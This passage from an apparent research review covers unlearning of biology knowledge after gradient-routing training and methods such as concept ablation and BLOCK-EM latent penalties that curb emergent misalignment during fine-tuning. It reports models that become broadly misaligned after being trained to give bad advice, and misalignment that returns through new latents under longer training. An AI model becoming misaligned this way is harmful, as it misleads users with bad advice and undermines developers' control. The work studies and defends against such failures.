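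They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. They used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps, depending on the model, and ordinary training for the rest. They used SGTM only to separate biology from other subjects, so they did not remove the reserved part afterwards.

To check that this had worked, the team averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 passages and compared biology passages with the others. By three measures, the two groups moved further apart as the share of SGTM training grew. Most of the change came between 40 and 60%, so the six models effectively formed two clusters. As a control, the team compared general articles with articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which SGTM was not meant to separate. These groups also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

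The team then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- *Weighted gradient ascent* (WGA) makes biology text less probable, with the most emphasis on words the model predicts confidently, while continuing ordinary training on other text.
- *Weight divergence regularisation* (WDR) continues ordinary training on the other text while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- RMU uses biology text as its forget set and the other text as its retain set.

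They compared the models at the point where loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. The retain cost is the rise in loss on text about unrelated subjects at that point.

| Method | Reduction in retain cost in the most separated models | Effect on related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | Also about 4 times lower |
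| WDR | About 1.3 times lower | Lower, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |

The effect had the same direction under all three methods, but it was weak for WDR, where the margins of error overlapped. RMU's downsides were tiny in every model. The model with 20% SGTM training was also an exception under RMU, since it did about as well as the most separated group.

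This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes side effects, because the researchers changed how far the model separated the subjects while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. The result also suggests that some of the overlap in an ordinary model is avoidable, since the same text can produce a model with less sharing.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM changes other things too. It concentrates biology knowledge in a few reserved weights, so unlearning might have been cleaner because the knowledge was in one place, not because its representation was distinct. Models trained with more SGTM may also have started with less biology knowledge, as the 85% loss in Shilov and colleagues' full version suggests. Wybitul and colleagues measured every change from the model's own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may not mean that the same knowledge was removed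 from a model that knew less.

It is also uncertain whether the result applies to harmful behaviour in large models. Biology on Wikipedia is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, so it is probably easier to label and separate than dual-use knowledge.

### Removing directions during fine-tuning

A developer who cannot repeat a model's original training can still control what the model learns from fine-tuning. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without using them.

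Nadaf used this kind of ablation to remove the persona subspace, which prevented emergent misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The effect depended on the choice of subspace, since removing a random one of the same size barely changed the rate of misaligned answers (27.5%, compared with 27.7% without any removal). The narrow task was to give bad advice, and Nadaf measured it with the same alignment ratings, so an edit that made every answer better would automatically lower the task score. The result therefore does not show how much the ablation would impair learning of a useful task.

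Removing the same subspace after training, while an already misaligned model was running, was less effective and eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Blocking weight updates along the subspace during training left the rate of misaligned answers essentially unchanged (26.6% compared with 26.7%). The two training experiments adjusted different sets of weights, so the comparison between them is imperfect. Still, the weight-blocking result suggests that knowing which direction matters in the activations is not enough to tell which weight changes produce it.

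Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, achieved a better trade-off with a milder constraint. They identified 20 sparse autoencoder latents in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. For latents that promote misalignment, it is

penalty = λ × the sum of ReLU(z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's value in the model under training, z₀ is its value in the original model and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning raises a latent above its original value, so the model can keep using it as before. Latents that protect against misalignment receive the opposite penalty, for falling below their original values.

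Averaged over six kinds of bad advice, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by only about 4%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The latents came from financial advice alone but also worked for the other subjects. In these tests, the method had a better trade-off than preventative steering, which adds a trait's direction during training.

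When training continued for several more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new latents in the same layer that could now produce it, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. Their original 20 latents evidently covered only some of the directions the model could use.

Orgad and colleagues also separated narrow from broad learning by setting a small group of weights to zero before fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice but became less misaligned on other subjects. Removing the weights needed for harmful answers did not have this effect, so harmful answers and broad misalignment seem to depend on different weights. A developer would therefore have to find and test a separate edit for each.
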